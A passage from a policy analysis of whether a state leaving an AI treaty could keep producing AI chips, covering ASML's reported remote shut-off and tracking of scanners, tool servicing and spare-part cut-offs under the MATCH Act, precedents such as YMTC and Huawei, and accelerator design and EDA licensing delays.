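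Fouquet was talking about ending servicing, not about sending a stop command, and he was arguing against a law that would cost ASML business. Even so, his remarks are hard to reconcile with ASML having a dependable way to shut off its DUV machines from abroad. If it could stop them whenever it liked, it would not need its engineers in Chinese fabs to keep control of them.

### Does ASML know where its machines are?

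During a dispute in 2026, ASML said much more about tracking its machines than it had ever said publicly about disabling them. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told the company's leaders in several meetings that an EUV machine might have reached China. After a meeting in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington to rebut this. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China. It wrote that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers could not move a machine without its help.

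Senior US officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment to China, and the dispute became public on 19 June. The officials declined to provide documents and did not say they had proof of a working machine there. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). It also argued that nobody could easily move or run a 180-tonne machine without its knowledge, since each one needs constant servicing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

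In July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the authorities were not taking any enforcement action at the time, and declined to discuss what other countries might have shared. ASML has held to its position, and Fouquet, its CEO, said in an interview reported in 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) that the company knows the location and operating state of every EUV machine.

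The public evidence supports ASML's side of this argument, at least for complete machines. Separate parts would be much easier to move unnoticed. ASML's tracking could help a treaty body, because a group of EUV machines going offline together would be an early warning. It would help less in an open breakout, when everyone would already know where the machines were. Detecting that a machine has gone offline also doesn't mean that ASML could stop it afterwards.

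ASML's knowledge of DUV machines seems to depend more on its own staff. At the Semafor event, Fouquet said that the company learns the true condition of a machine after delivery by servicing it. If the state expelled ASML's engineers, much of that knowledge would soon be out of date.

### Would the threat keep a state in the treaty?

A threat to shut the machines off from abroad would deter a government only if the government believed that the ability existed, that someone would use it, that it would work after the network link was cut, and that local engineers could not get the machines running again.

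The belief that the machines can be switched off from abroad currently rests mainly on the Bloomberg report. The news site heise online saw the report's publication as a warning to China, which makes sense, because a secret ability cannot deter anyone. ASML has not commented, which leaves room for doubt. Demonstrating the shut-off would remove some of that doubt, but a customer would lose production and the state's engineers would get a chance to study how it works.

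It is more doubtful that anyone would use this power. ASML would probably wait for its government to decide. When Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch news programme, asked it about Chinese customers with military ties, the company replied that national security was the responsibility of governments. The Dutch government would then have to weigh the damage to its own side. Stopping TSMC's machines would hurt phone, computer and car makers everywhere, as well as ASML, whose largest EUV customer is TSMC. The United States could retaliate directly, because ASML makes EUV light sources in San Diego. A shut-off would do the least damage to the Dutch side if few others needed the target state's chips, but such a state would also have less chipmaking capacity to use in a breakout.

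The threat can also be carried out only once. The risk of a shutdown gives the state a reason to stay in the treaty, but once the machines are off, it has a strong reason to repair or replace them, and ASML's other customers know that the same could happen to them. An offer to switch the machines back on would preserve some leverage, but only until local engineers restarted them without ASML's help.

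The third belief, that the shut-off would still work without a network link, has the least public evidence behind it. Bloomberg's sources tied the shut-off to servicing and updates, both of which the state could refuse. A machine that needed a permission that expired unless renewed would stop working without a link, but there is no public evidence that ASML's machines have this feature.

The evidence on repair is mixed. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that possessing an EUV machine does not give a country the experience, suppliers and maintenance skills to run it competitively. But the paper considers a smuggled machine in a country that had never used one in production, and TSMC has run EUV machines for years. According to the Bangkok Post version of the Bloomberg story, ASML has joint service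 contracts with some customers, including TSMC, that do some routine maintenance themselves and have access to their machines' systems. TSMC's engineers would therefore start with a large advantage, though they would still depend on ASML for parts.

A government that gave each of the four conditions an 80 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones did, would put the chance of a lasting shut-off at 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. That risk might deter a government with only a mild wish to leave, but one that thought its survival depended on advanced AI might well accept it.

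### Preparing for a shut-off

A state that plans to leave can choose the date and prepare for it. It could stockpile parts, train more maintenance staff and schedule production so that many wafers had passed their critical layers by the day of exit. China's large stock of scanners, which WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) described as a hoard, shows that preparation on this scale is possible. Chinese companies built it up while export controls were tightening, when they had much the same incentive to stockpile as they would before a treaty exit.

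The threat of a shut-off also gives buyers a long-term reason to replace foreign tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Fouquet has made the same argument, and says that ASML has held nearly 100 percent of China's lithography market for almost 30 years. Both men have a commercial interest in opposing the restrictions, because ASML expected China to provide about a fifth of its 2026 sales. Still, their reasoning about sales restrictions should also apply to a shut-off. A fab owner who knows that a foreign government can stop a machine will pay more for one that the government cannot stop. This incentive matters less for EUV in the near term, because no other company sells a comparable machine.

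### The value of a few months

A shut-off could be worthwhile even if the state eventually got around it. A few months' delay would give other governments time to agree on sanctions, move their own chip orders elsewhere or negotiate the state's return to the treaty. If the world's computing power kept growing at its 2025 rate, six months without new chips would also cut the state's share of it by about 40 percent.

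But the delay would affect only new production. The state could still train models on the chips it already had and finish any accelerator wafers that were past their EUV layers. A shut-off would therefore cause the longest delay for a state that had few AI chips and was using its EUV fabs for other products when it left. Among today's chipmaking states, South Korea comes closest to that description. The reported EUV shut-off would not delay China.

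## How long would the tools run without vendor service and spare parts?

A toolmaker could slow a withdrawing state by recalling its engineers and refusing to ship parts. Unlike the reported shut-off, this would affect DUV machines as well as EUV ones, so it is a more serious threat to China. The machines would keep running at first. Published guesses about how long they would last range from less than a year to indefinitely, and most come from people with a stake in the answer.

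### What the engineers do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026) defines servicing very broadly. The definition includes installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustments, whether in person or remote. It also includes passing on good maintenance practice.

Field engineers do most of this work inside the fab. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition tools, keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs. They spend much of their time on calibration. A scanner has to align each pattern to within a few nanometres of the one below it, and heat and worn parts gradually worsen that alignment. Engineers print test wafers, measure the errors and correct the machine's settings, often with diagnostic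 software that only the vendor has.

When a complex module fails, the vendor usually swaps it for a tested one and sends the failed one to a factory to be rebuilt. After a cut-off, the fab would lose access to both new modules and the factory that rebuilds failed ones.

The vendors' engineers might not leave. According to ChinaTalk, the field engineers at Chinese fabs are mostly Chinese, and ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally or through subcontractors. A fab could hire them the next day, probably at higher pay. It would still lose the specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for some difficult jobs, along with the vendor's software and phone support from its experts. But ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem than people.

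### Which parts wear out

| Machine | Parts that wear out | Rough time between replacements |
|---|---|---|
| DUV scanner | Laser chambers and optics, seals, wafer-table surfaces | About a year for laser chambers, longer for most others |
| EUV scanner | Tin droplet generator, collector mirror | Weeks to months |
| Etching tool | Rings, liners and other surfaces facing the plasma | Weeks to months |
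| Deposition tool | Gas showerheads, heaters, metal targets | Months |
| Inspection tool | Lamps, lasers, detectors | Months to years |

These intervals are only rough, because toolmakers and fabs keep their exact figures private and a busy machine wears faster.

The laser is the part of a DUV scanner that wears out fastest. It fires up to 6,000 pulses a second, and each pulse slightly erodes the electrodes in its discharge chambers. A chamber that lasted 50 billion pulses could fire continuously at that rate for 96 days, or for about a year if it fired a quarter of the time. The main laser suppliers are Cymer, an American company owned by ASML, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The projection lens, made by Zeiss in Germany, lasts for many years, but a damaged one would be extremely hard to replace.

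EUV scanners need servicing far more often. They make their light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. The nozzle that produces the droplets clogs, and tin settles on the mirror that collects the light. ASML has made both parts last longer, but without replacements an EUV fleet would probably start losing output within months. TSMC's engineers already do some routine maintenance, which would help their spares last longer.

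Etching tools carve patterns with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also eats away the inside of the machine. The rings and liners that face the plasma wear out, and a fab may replace some of them every few weeks. Independent companies, including Chinese ones, already make these parts, which are mostly precisely machined silicon, quartz or ceramic. The electrical parts are harder to replace. In June 2026 the MATCH Act's lead sponsor offered a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which suggested parts that might qualify as chokepoints. They included the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place, the generators that power the plasma, deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers. Officials would still have to check whether China could make each one in volume.

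A fab can keep processing wafers without its inspection tools, but its engineers would no longer see defects early. An etcher that drifted out of specification might then spoil weeks of production before anyone noticed at final test. KLA, an American company, dominates the market for inspection tools.

In an emergency, a fab would depart from the vendor's maintenance schedule. It could run parts past their recommended life, slow its machines down, or repair modules that a vendor would normally discard. Yield would fall, but a government determined to make AI chips might tolerate that for a year or two.

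### Materials that run out sooner

Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats each wafer before printing, could run short before any spare part. Japanese companies supply most of the advanced kinds. A fab can't stockpile it for years, because most photoresists keep for only about six months to a year, even when refrigerated. The fab would have to test any local replacement layer by layer, and mistakes are expensive. In January 2019, a single bad batch of photoresist cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue for the quarter.

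Special gases are easier to stockpile. Lasers use neon and fluorine, and etching and deposition tools use dozens of other gases. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied roughly half the world's chip-grade neon. Its two main producers stopped work when Russia invaded, but fabs kept running by drawing on stocks, recycling gas and buying elsewhere. China now produces a lot of neon.

A mask blank is the coated plate that is made into a mask, and a pellicle is a thin film that keeps dust off the finished mask. Japanese companies lead in both. A fab would need few new blanks to keep printing the same design, but switching to a new accelerator would take a full set, which means dozens. DUV pellicles last a long time, while EUV pellicles wear out after thousands of wafers. A fab can print without EUV pellicles if it accepts more defects.

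The closest precedent for a materials cut-off came in July 2019, when Japan tightened export licensing for photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and one other material bound for South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix used their stocks, found other suppliers and kept producing. But Japan also kept granting some licences, so the effect of a complete refusal is unknown.

### Three chipmakers that lost suppliers

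Fujian Jinhua was a new Chinese maker of memory chips that planned to process about 60,000 wafers a month. In late October 2018, the US government barred American companies from supplying it without a licence. Engineers from the American toolmakers left within days, and UMC, the Taiwanese partner developing Jinhua's process, suspended work. Jinhua had only been making trial wafers, and by early 2019 it was reportedly preparing to stop even those. It took years to recover enough to sell older kinds of memory.

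Jinhua is the strongest evidence for the view that a cut-off would work. It lost its process partner as well as its toolmakers, so in that respect the cut-off was close to total. But Jinhua had barely started using its machines and had no working process of its own. A state with stored tools or an empty new fab would be in a similar position, but a fab that had made chips for years would have trained staff, a proven process and a stock of spare parts.

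Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is a better comparison for such a fab. It makes flash memory in Wuhan and was processing around 100,000 wafers a month when the United States imposed new controls in October 2022. American toolmakers again pulled out their staff within days. The US government added YMTC to its trade blacklist that December, and the company reportedly laid off about a tenth of its workers the next month. Analysts expected it to fall behind, and some thought it might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory.

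YMTC delayed its expansion but kept producing. Industry estimates put its output at around 130,000 wafers a month by 2025. Early that year, TechInsights found that it was selling a new generation of flash memory with more layers than its 2022 chips. This case is especially useful because flash memory depends more on etching and deposition than on fine lithography, so YMTC had lost service on the American machines that mattered most to it. But Dutch and Japanese companies could still serve it in many cases, it had large stocks, and the state gave it billions of dollars. Its survival therefore doesn't show that it could have withstood losing all foreign suppliers at once.

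SMIC's troubles in 2025 were much smaller. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*, a problem during scheduled annual maintenance in the first quarter made production lines less accurate and lowered yield. Newly installed tools then failed to perform as expected during SMIC's checks. The problems lasted for more than a month, and SMIC warned that they would cut its second-quarter revenue by up to 6 percent, but revenue fell by less than 2 percent. By the second quarter of 2026, it had grown by about a third, to $3 billion.

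Tom's Hardware links the maintenance accident to the US ban on American engineers servicing advanced tools in China, which left SMIC's own staff doing work they were not formally qualified for. SMIC did not make this link, and accidents also happen at fabs with full vendor support. The article attributes the faults in the new tools to suppliers rushing deliveries and skipping the usual assembly and tests at their own factories. SMIC had to divert between $30 million and $75 million from its research budget to fix the tools.

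The case provides little evidence about a total cut-off, because ASML and Tokyo Electron were still serving SMIC. But it shows that losing service can hurt a fab before any machine stops for good. The fab keeps producing wafers, but fewer of the chips on them work, which could be a serious loss for large AI dies.

### The fight over the MATCH Act

American toolmakers have been unable to service advanced Chinese fabs since 2022, but their Dutch and Japanese rivals still can. The MATCH Act was introduced in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026 to end this difference. The original bill gave allied governments 150 days to refuse licences for servicing tools at advanced Chinese fabs. If they did not, the United States would impose the ban itself, claiming authority over foreign machines because they contain American technology. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. Fabs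 in China that foreign companies already owned and operated would be exempt.

Supporters believe that the ban would gradually disable China's best fabs. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, predicts in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". The group calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain, and considers it unfair that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their competitors. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, argues that China will eventually push ASML out of the market anyway, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

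The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach outside the United States. It believes each country should set its own export rules, and a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch now control servicing through their own licences, so they are objecting to the US making the decision, and we can't tell from this what they would do after a treaty exit. ASML's executives instead argue, as described above, that the restrictions would speed up Chinese toolmaking and that others would maintain the machines.

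ASML also has a lot of money at stake. IO+ estimates that ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from service in China and has up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales at risk. China could also retaliate. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. After a treaty exit, a government could use similar rules to order a toolmaker's local branch to keep working, or take the spare parts in the branch's warehouses.

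Experts disagree about how long the tools would keep working. ChinaTalk mentions some who think all the affected tools would be unusable within a year, but it doubts that Chinese fabs would stop running. None of these forecasts includes figures for how many spare parts Chinese fabs hold or how often they use them, and the answer depends mostly on those figures.

### What the final bill may require

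Lawmakers softened the bill several times as it moved through Congress. By 16 April, according to Freifeld of Reuters, they had scaled it back but kept a ban on selling DUV immersion machines anywhere in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April. The June amendment would require a licence for servicing but would no longer require officials to refuse it, and it would extend the deadline from 150 to 240 days. Senators planned to add their own version to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

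On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final defence bill. Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported on 4 December that American officials would have to negotiate with allies before extending US controls to foreign companies. Congress had not yet released the final text, and both houses still had to pass it.

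How officials would decide on licence applications therefore remains unknown. Refusing nearly all of them would come close to the original ban. If officials approved most, little would change at first, but the United States would be able to stop servicing quickly.

For a treaty, that second outcome could be more useful than a ban. The threat of a cut-off would matter much more to a fab that still relied on ASML's engineers when its government withdrew than to one that had found other suppliers during five years without them. The long deadlines are a weakness in either case. The House bill refers to the risk that China would stockpile equipment if officials extended the bill's deadline, and a treaty's notice period would also allow time for stockpiling.

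Any cut-off would also depend on the supplier countries continuing to cooperate. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. According to ChinaTalk, European governments told their companies to continue, and the United States dropped the sanctions a few months later. Allies would have a stronger motive to cooperate against a state that had just broken an AI treaty, especially if they were members themselves. But the toolmakers would still lose money, and some governments might prefer to keep ties with the state that had left.

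### Would the cut-off teach China to build scanners?

The lithography engineer who writes as @lithos_graphein argues that the MATCH Act would have the opposite of its intended effect. China's roughly 350 advanced immersion scanners contain closely guarded technology, and ASML controls what happens to them as long as it services them. If ASML had to leave, Chinese companies would be free to maintain the machines and copy them part by part.

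@lithos_graphein thinks the machines' data would be worth even more than their parts. Each scanner constantly records its performance, and the fabs that own the scanners can't see much of this data. ASML uses it to find weaknesses and improve the next model. According to @lithos_graphein, a Chinese toolmaker such as Shanghai Aishengna could use data from hundreds of machines to learn how to build its own scanners, and export controls on scanners would then no longer matter.

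The argument also relies on the claim that as long as Chinese fabs can buy and service some ASML scanners, they have little reason to risk production on an unproven local machine, so Chinese toolmakers get no chance to improve. Nikon's experience supports this. Even Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, although the author rates them as highly as ASML's.

This is a good reason to doubt that a servicing ban would hold China back for long, but a weaker reason to think a ban would give China the technology. China already owns the machines and could dismantle one today, though it would lose a scanner and perhaps its service contract. The data may also be hard to use, since it might be encrypted and engineers could not learn how to make a better lens from a list of a machine's errors. The same author insists that there are no shortcuts in lithography and that Chinese firms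 have been failing at it for nearly two decades. Data from a fleet of machines seems unlikely to change that suddenly.

Even if a withdrawing state could learn to build scanners from old ones, doing so would take years, and the state would be trying to make as many AI chips as possible in the first year or two. Copying worn parts is much easier than copying a scanner and could begin to help within months.

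### What China could replace

The April version of the MATCH Act named ten Chinese toolmakers that its sponsors wanted to cut off from American technology. Together they make tools for etching, deposition, cleaning, polishing, photoresist coating, inspection and lithography. China therefore has at least one supplier for almost every main step, though some of the machines are far better than others.

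Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition. According to ChinaTalk, their tools for these steps are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although they may process fewer wafers an hour and China could not quickly make enough to replace every foreign machine. A fab could manage to add a few at a time. Getting a new etcher to match the results of the machine it replaces can take months of testing, so a fab would want to finish this work before its government left the treaty.

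Chinese inspection tools are further behind, and lithography is the weakest area. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. By some estimates, China will be making scanners like the restricted ones by 2030, but @lithos_graphein considers that too optimistic. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built an EUV prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. A state leaving a treaty today could not count on either machine to replace ASML scanners in large numbers.

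Beijing RSLaser makes excimer lasers, the type used in DUV scanners, and ChinaTalk suggests that it could replace Cymer or Gigaphoton as a supplier for Chinese fabs. It is unclear whether its lasers would be as powerful or last as long. Unauthorised companies also sell copies of many tool parts, sometimes made from leaked designs. Independent engineers can do fairly demanding work on older ASML machines, as the upgrades described earlier show. China could probably replace most simple parts and, after a delay, some complex ones, but almost no high-end optics.

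### A worked example of a shrinking fleet

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why the forecasts disagree so much. Let a state have N identical machines, each needing a certain scarce part λ times a year, and let S be the number of spares in stock on the day of the cut-off. The fleet uses λN parts a year, so the stock lasts:

time at full output = S / (λN) years

After that, the state has to take parts from its own machines. When a part fails, engineers scrap that machine and recover k usable parts from it, which repair the next k machines that fail. The state therefore loses one machine for every 1 + k failures, and the fleet shrinks at a yearly rate of:

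rate of decline = λ / (1 + k)

Suppose a fleet has 100 machines and 50 spares for a part that fails once every two years (λ = 0.5), and each scrapped machine yields four usable parts (k = 4). The spares last one year, after which the fleet shrinks by about 10 percent a year. For a fleet like this, losing vendor service and spare parts would hardly slow a breakout.

Suppose instead that the part fails three times a year (λ = 3) and each scrapped machine provides only one good part (k = 1). The same 50 spares last two months, and the number of running machines then halves in less than six more months. A year after the cut-off, about 29 of the 100 machines would still be running. These values are invented, but the slow case is more like the durable parts of a DUV scanner, and the fast case is more like an EUV light source.

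Even in the fast case, the fleet would do about 64 percent of its normal work over the first year, mostly in the early months, when output matters most to a breakout. The state could also use its remaining machines only for AI chips. On the most cautious capacity estimate above, Huawei's Ascend 950 processors take up about 6,000 of China's 20,000 advanced wafers a month, or 30 percent. If yield held up, the 29 surviving machines could almost match today's output of these processors.

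If the state could make or smuggle p parts a year, the fleet would stop shrinking at p/λ machines, the number those parts could sustain. In the fast case, 150 parts a year would keep 50 machines running indefinitely. Even a small, poor-quality source of the right part could therefore be very valuable to a state that can't fully replace its foreign suppliers.

The example leaves out several things, most of which would reduce the state's output. Real machines contain many scarce parts, and the one that runs out first determines how quickly machines are lost. Parts from a scrapped machine are already partly worn. Yield would also fall as calibration slipped, so the number of good chips would drop faster than the number of machines. But a state with idle machines could strip those first without losing output, and a state that expected to leave could build up S in advance unless the treaty capped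 its spares.

### If the United States left

A cut-off would affect the United States very differently, because American factories make many of the parts. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, three of the world's largest toolmakers, are American, so American fabs would keep full service for most of their etching, deposition and inspection tools. In San Diego, Cymer makes DUV lasers and ASML makes EUV light sources. ASML, a Dutch company, owns both operations, but the US government could order them to keep supplying American fabs.

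The parts that wear out fastest in a scanner are therefore the ones the United States is best placed to keep making. It would still depend on the Netherlands for complete scanners and many of their modules, on Germany for the projection optics and the powerful lasers inside EUV light sources, and on Japan for most photoresist and mask blanks. Some companies make photoresist in the United States, but not every kind an advanced fab uses. Losing Japanese materials might hurt American fabs sooner than losing ASML's engineers would.

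Other governments would also find it hard to start such a cut-off. ASML can't build its scanners without light sources from San Diego, and fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American etching and inspection tools. If these governments stopped supplies to the United States, it could withhold those light sources and tools in return. The June amendment to the MATCH Act would use the same leverage, enforcing its rules partly by restricting what toolmakers abroad may do with American components.

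Taiwan and South Korea have no comparable protection. They run large EUV fleets that need frequent replacement parts, and they buy most of their advanced tools from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Their engineers are among the best in the world at running these machines, and their fabs hold more spares than most. But if all three countries refused to sell to them, their most advanced lines would probably still decline much faster than China's DUV lines.

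## Would the state have an accelerator design ready to make?

A working fab can't make an AI chip without masks made from a finished design drawn for its own process node. A design for another company's node won't work, even if both companies call their node 7 nm, because each foundry has its own rules for the width of wires, the gaps between them and where transistors can go. There are more than 25,000 such rules at 3 nm, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Chips printed from a layout drawn to another foundry's rules would be full of short circuits and broken connections.

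Getting an accelerator design ready could take from no time to more than two years, depending on what design work the state has on file when it leaves the treaty.

### From architecture to layout

Engineers start with the architecture, which sets how many computing cores the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves around the chip. They then write the logic as register transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do at each tick of the clock but not where any transistor goes. Most of this code can be reused at a different foundry. Accelerator designs also contain a lot of repetition. Huawei's first Ascend 910, for example, had 32 copies of the same core.

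Only about 20 to 30 percent of the logic code (RTL) in a typical modern processor is new and written in-house, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). The rest comes from earlier designs or from ready-made blocks licensed from specialist companies. The two kinds of block an accelerator needs most are the interface to its high-bandwidth memory and the fast links to other chips. Both contain circuits that the vendor has laid out and tested for one particular node, so a designer who changes foundry needs new versions, which may not exist yet. Synopsys, one of the largest vendors, had no blocks ready for Intel's 18A node when early customers were choosing suppliers, and Kundojjala and colleagues report that it lost those orders to Cadence.

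The next step is physical layout. EDA software translates the RTL into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits from the foundry's library, then places them on the die and wires them together. The PDK specifies each cell's size, switching speed and power use, and the shapes the fab can print. A layout team repeats this process many times, because a wire that is slightly too long can make a signal arrive late and force changes elsewhere.

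Checking the design takes longer than drawing it. Engineers simulate millions of situations, prove some properties mathematically, and run the whole design on emulators, racks of hardware that imitate the chip before it exists. A flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation. Kundojjala and colleagues put verification at 8 to 15 months and layout at 4 to 7 months, with some overlap. A chip at 7 nm or below takes 12 to 24 months to get from RTL to tape-out. From first concept, it usually takes two to three years (HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat To NVIDIA*).

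### Masks, first silicon and corrections

After tape-out, software distorts the patterns slightly to cancel out blurring when the scanner prints them, and a mask shop makes the masks. An advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars. SMIC needs more masks for a chip than a fab with EUV would, because it uses more exposures, each with its own mask.

The first working samples, called first silicon, usually arrive 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out. A foundry can cut several weeks from this by moving the wafers to the front of every queue. Wong and colleagues write that this first version rarely goes into production. Engineers can work around some faults by changing the chip's built-in software, but others require a corrected version of the chip. A small correction changes only the wiring and needs a few new masks. A large one goes back through verification and layout, usually needs a full mask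 set, and delays the product by 6 to 12 months.

A government in a hurry would accept faults that a company selling chips would have to fix. It could run the chip more slowly or switch off a broken feature. It could also start production wafers straight after tape-out and hold them just before the wiring layers while engineers tested the first samples. The fab could then finish the waiting wafers with corrected masks if the fault were in the wiring, but would have to scrap them if it were in the transistors.

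### Three levels of readiness

These durations give a rough idea of how long each starting point would hold up production.

| What the state has when it leaves | Work left | Wait before production wafers can start | Further delay if the first version needs a large correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accelerator already made on the fab's node | None, or a new mask set | None to about two months | None |
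| A finished accelerator design for another fab's node | New memory and link blocks, new layout, repeated checks | 6 to 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| No accelerator design | Everything | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 12 months |

The estimate in the middle row is the least certain. It is the normal layout time plus a few months to replace licensed blocks and repeat checks, and it depends on someone already making those blocks for the new node. If the state had to design its own memory interface, the wait could be nearly as long as in the bottom row.

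China is in the top row because SMIC already makes Huawei's Ascend chips. Taiwan is too, although most of the accelerators it makes were designed in the United States. TSMC already has the layout files and masks for those chips on its premises, because it needs them for production. Just after leaving a treaty, Taiwan's government could order TSMC to keep making NVIDIA's designs, whether or not NVIDIA agreed.

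The United States fits two rows of the table. TSMC's fab in Arizona could keep making the NVIDIA chips it makes now. But American companies designed their leading accelerators for TSMC's nodes, so Intel's fabs could not make them without a new layout. Samsung has made accelerators for the South Korean start-up Rebellions, so South Korea has at least one design of its own, though it does not rival NVIDIA's best.

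No major chipmaking state is entirely in the bottom row today. A smaller one could be, if its fabs had only ever made phone or car chips. It would still have the PDK and probably some engineers who had used it. A simple accelerator with one core copied many times might suit it better than an ambitious design.

### Huawei's move from TSMC to SMIC

Huawei is the best-documented case of an accelerator designer that lost its foundry. In 2019 it launched the Ascend 910, which TSMC made on its 7 nm node. In 2020 the US government barred foreign foundries from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company that September.

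The replacement, the Ascend 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, 25 months later. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, thinks Huawei probably didn't market it before early 2023. In June 2024, TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a Korean report that SMIC had been mass-producing the chip for more than half a year, so mass production had begun by the end of 2023. The move therefore took about two years to yield a documented product and perhaps three to reach mass production.

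Huawei made large changes to the old chip's design instead of only redrawing it, as photographs of the two dies show (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*). The new version has fewer working cores, 20 to 25 instead of 30 to 32, but each has a second unit for one type of arithmetic, and the chip holds more memory. CSET suggests that Huawei either switched off cores that didn't work because of SMIC's poor yield, or left cores out to fit more dies on each wafer because SMIC's capacity was limited. The chip's peak performance still rose, though CSET attributes a quarter of the advertised gain to a change in how Huawei counted operations.

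Two years is probably too long an estimate for moving a design to a node that already works. SMIC was still developing its 7 nm process for much of that time, so Huawei would have had to wait for the fab even with a finished layout. Huawei also chose to improve the chip. But it had one of the best design teams in China, and a weaker team might need longer.

Sales of the 910B also overstate how well the move went. While SMIC increased production, TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in breach of export controls. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025, because the dies could go into both the 910B and its successor. A state that lost its foreign foundry might not be able to keep getting dies from it, as Huawei did.

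### Chinese AI chip firms after November 2024

The discovery of those dies led to a second cut-off. TSMC told its Chinese AI customers that it would stop shipping them chips at 7 nm and below from 11 November 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Halt 7nm and Below Chip Shipments* (2024). The Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES expected those customers to move their orders to SMIC and Samsung.

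A year later, at least some had lowered their ambitions. In November 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that MetaX of Shanghai and other start-ups were turning to older nodes and linking several smaller chips to make up for the lost performance. These combinations used far more electricity. None of these reports gives the date of the first shipment of an accelerator that had moved from TSMC to a new foundry, so we can't time this case as we can Huawei's. But it suggests that twelve months was too short for some companies to regain the performance they had lost.

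A start-up with a finished layout might still have found no fab with room to make its chip, because Huawei takes a large share of SMIC's advanced capacity. During a breakout, a government could give such a company the capacity it needed. It could also tell the start-ups to drop their own designs and make Huawei's, which would avoid most of the delay.

### Six weeks without design software

A state that had to design or redraw an accelerator would need electronic design automation (EDA) software, and three companies supply nearly all of it for advanced chips. In 2025 the United States showed that it could quickly interrupt that supply.

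On 23 May, the US Commerce Department told Siemens and Cadence that they needed a licence to export certain EDA products to China. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025) describes an internal letter in which Synopsys told its staff in China that it was blocking sales and deliveries there and taking no new orders. The halt applied to all customers in the country, including the local employees of foreign companies. Synopsys also closed its support website to users in China.

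The cut-off was uneven at first. A source at a Chinese design company told Caixin that on 29 May Cadence's software and Siemens' Calibre could not be downloaded, but Synopsys' software still could (*Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025)). Calibre is important because TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to pass its checks before tape-out. A Siemens executive said the company had stopped delivering, licensing and supporting the affected products, including patches, but was still selling some of its circuit-board software in China (Schnitger Corp's *Siemens' update on US China EDA ban* (2025)).

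By mid-June, Synopsys was again selling some hardware and licensed blocks to existing Chinese customers, but not its main design tools. The Commerce Department withdrew the restriction on 2 July, and Synopsys began to restore access (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens had fully restored access by the next day, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Siemens, 2025).

Chinese engineers could keep designing chips during the restriction because the software already on their computers still worked, but they could not get new products, updates or support. The restriction lasted only six weeks, too short to show what would have happened when their licences ran out.

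### How the licences expire

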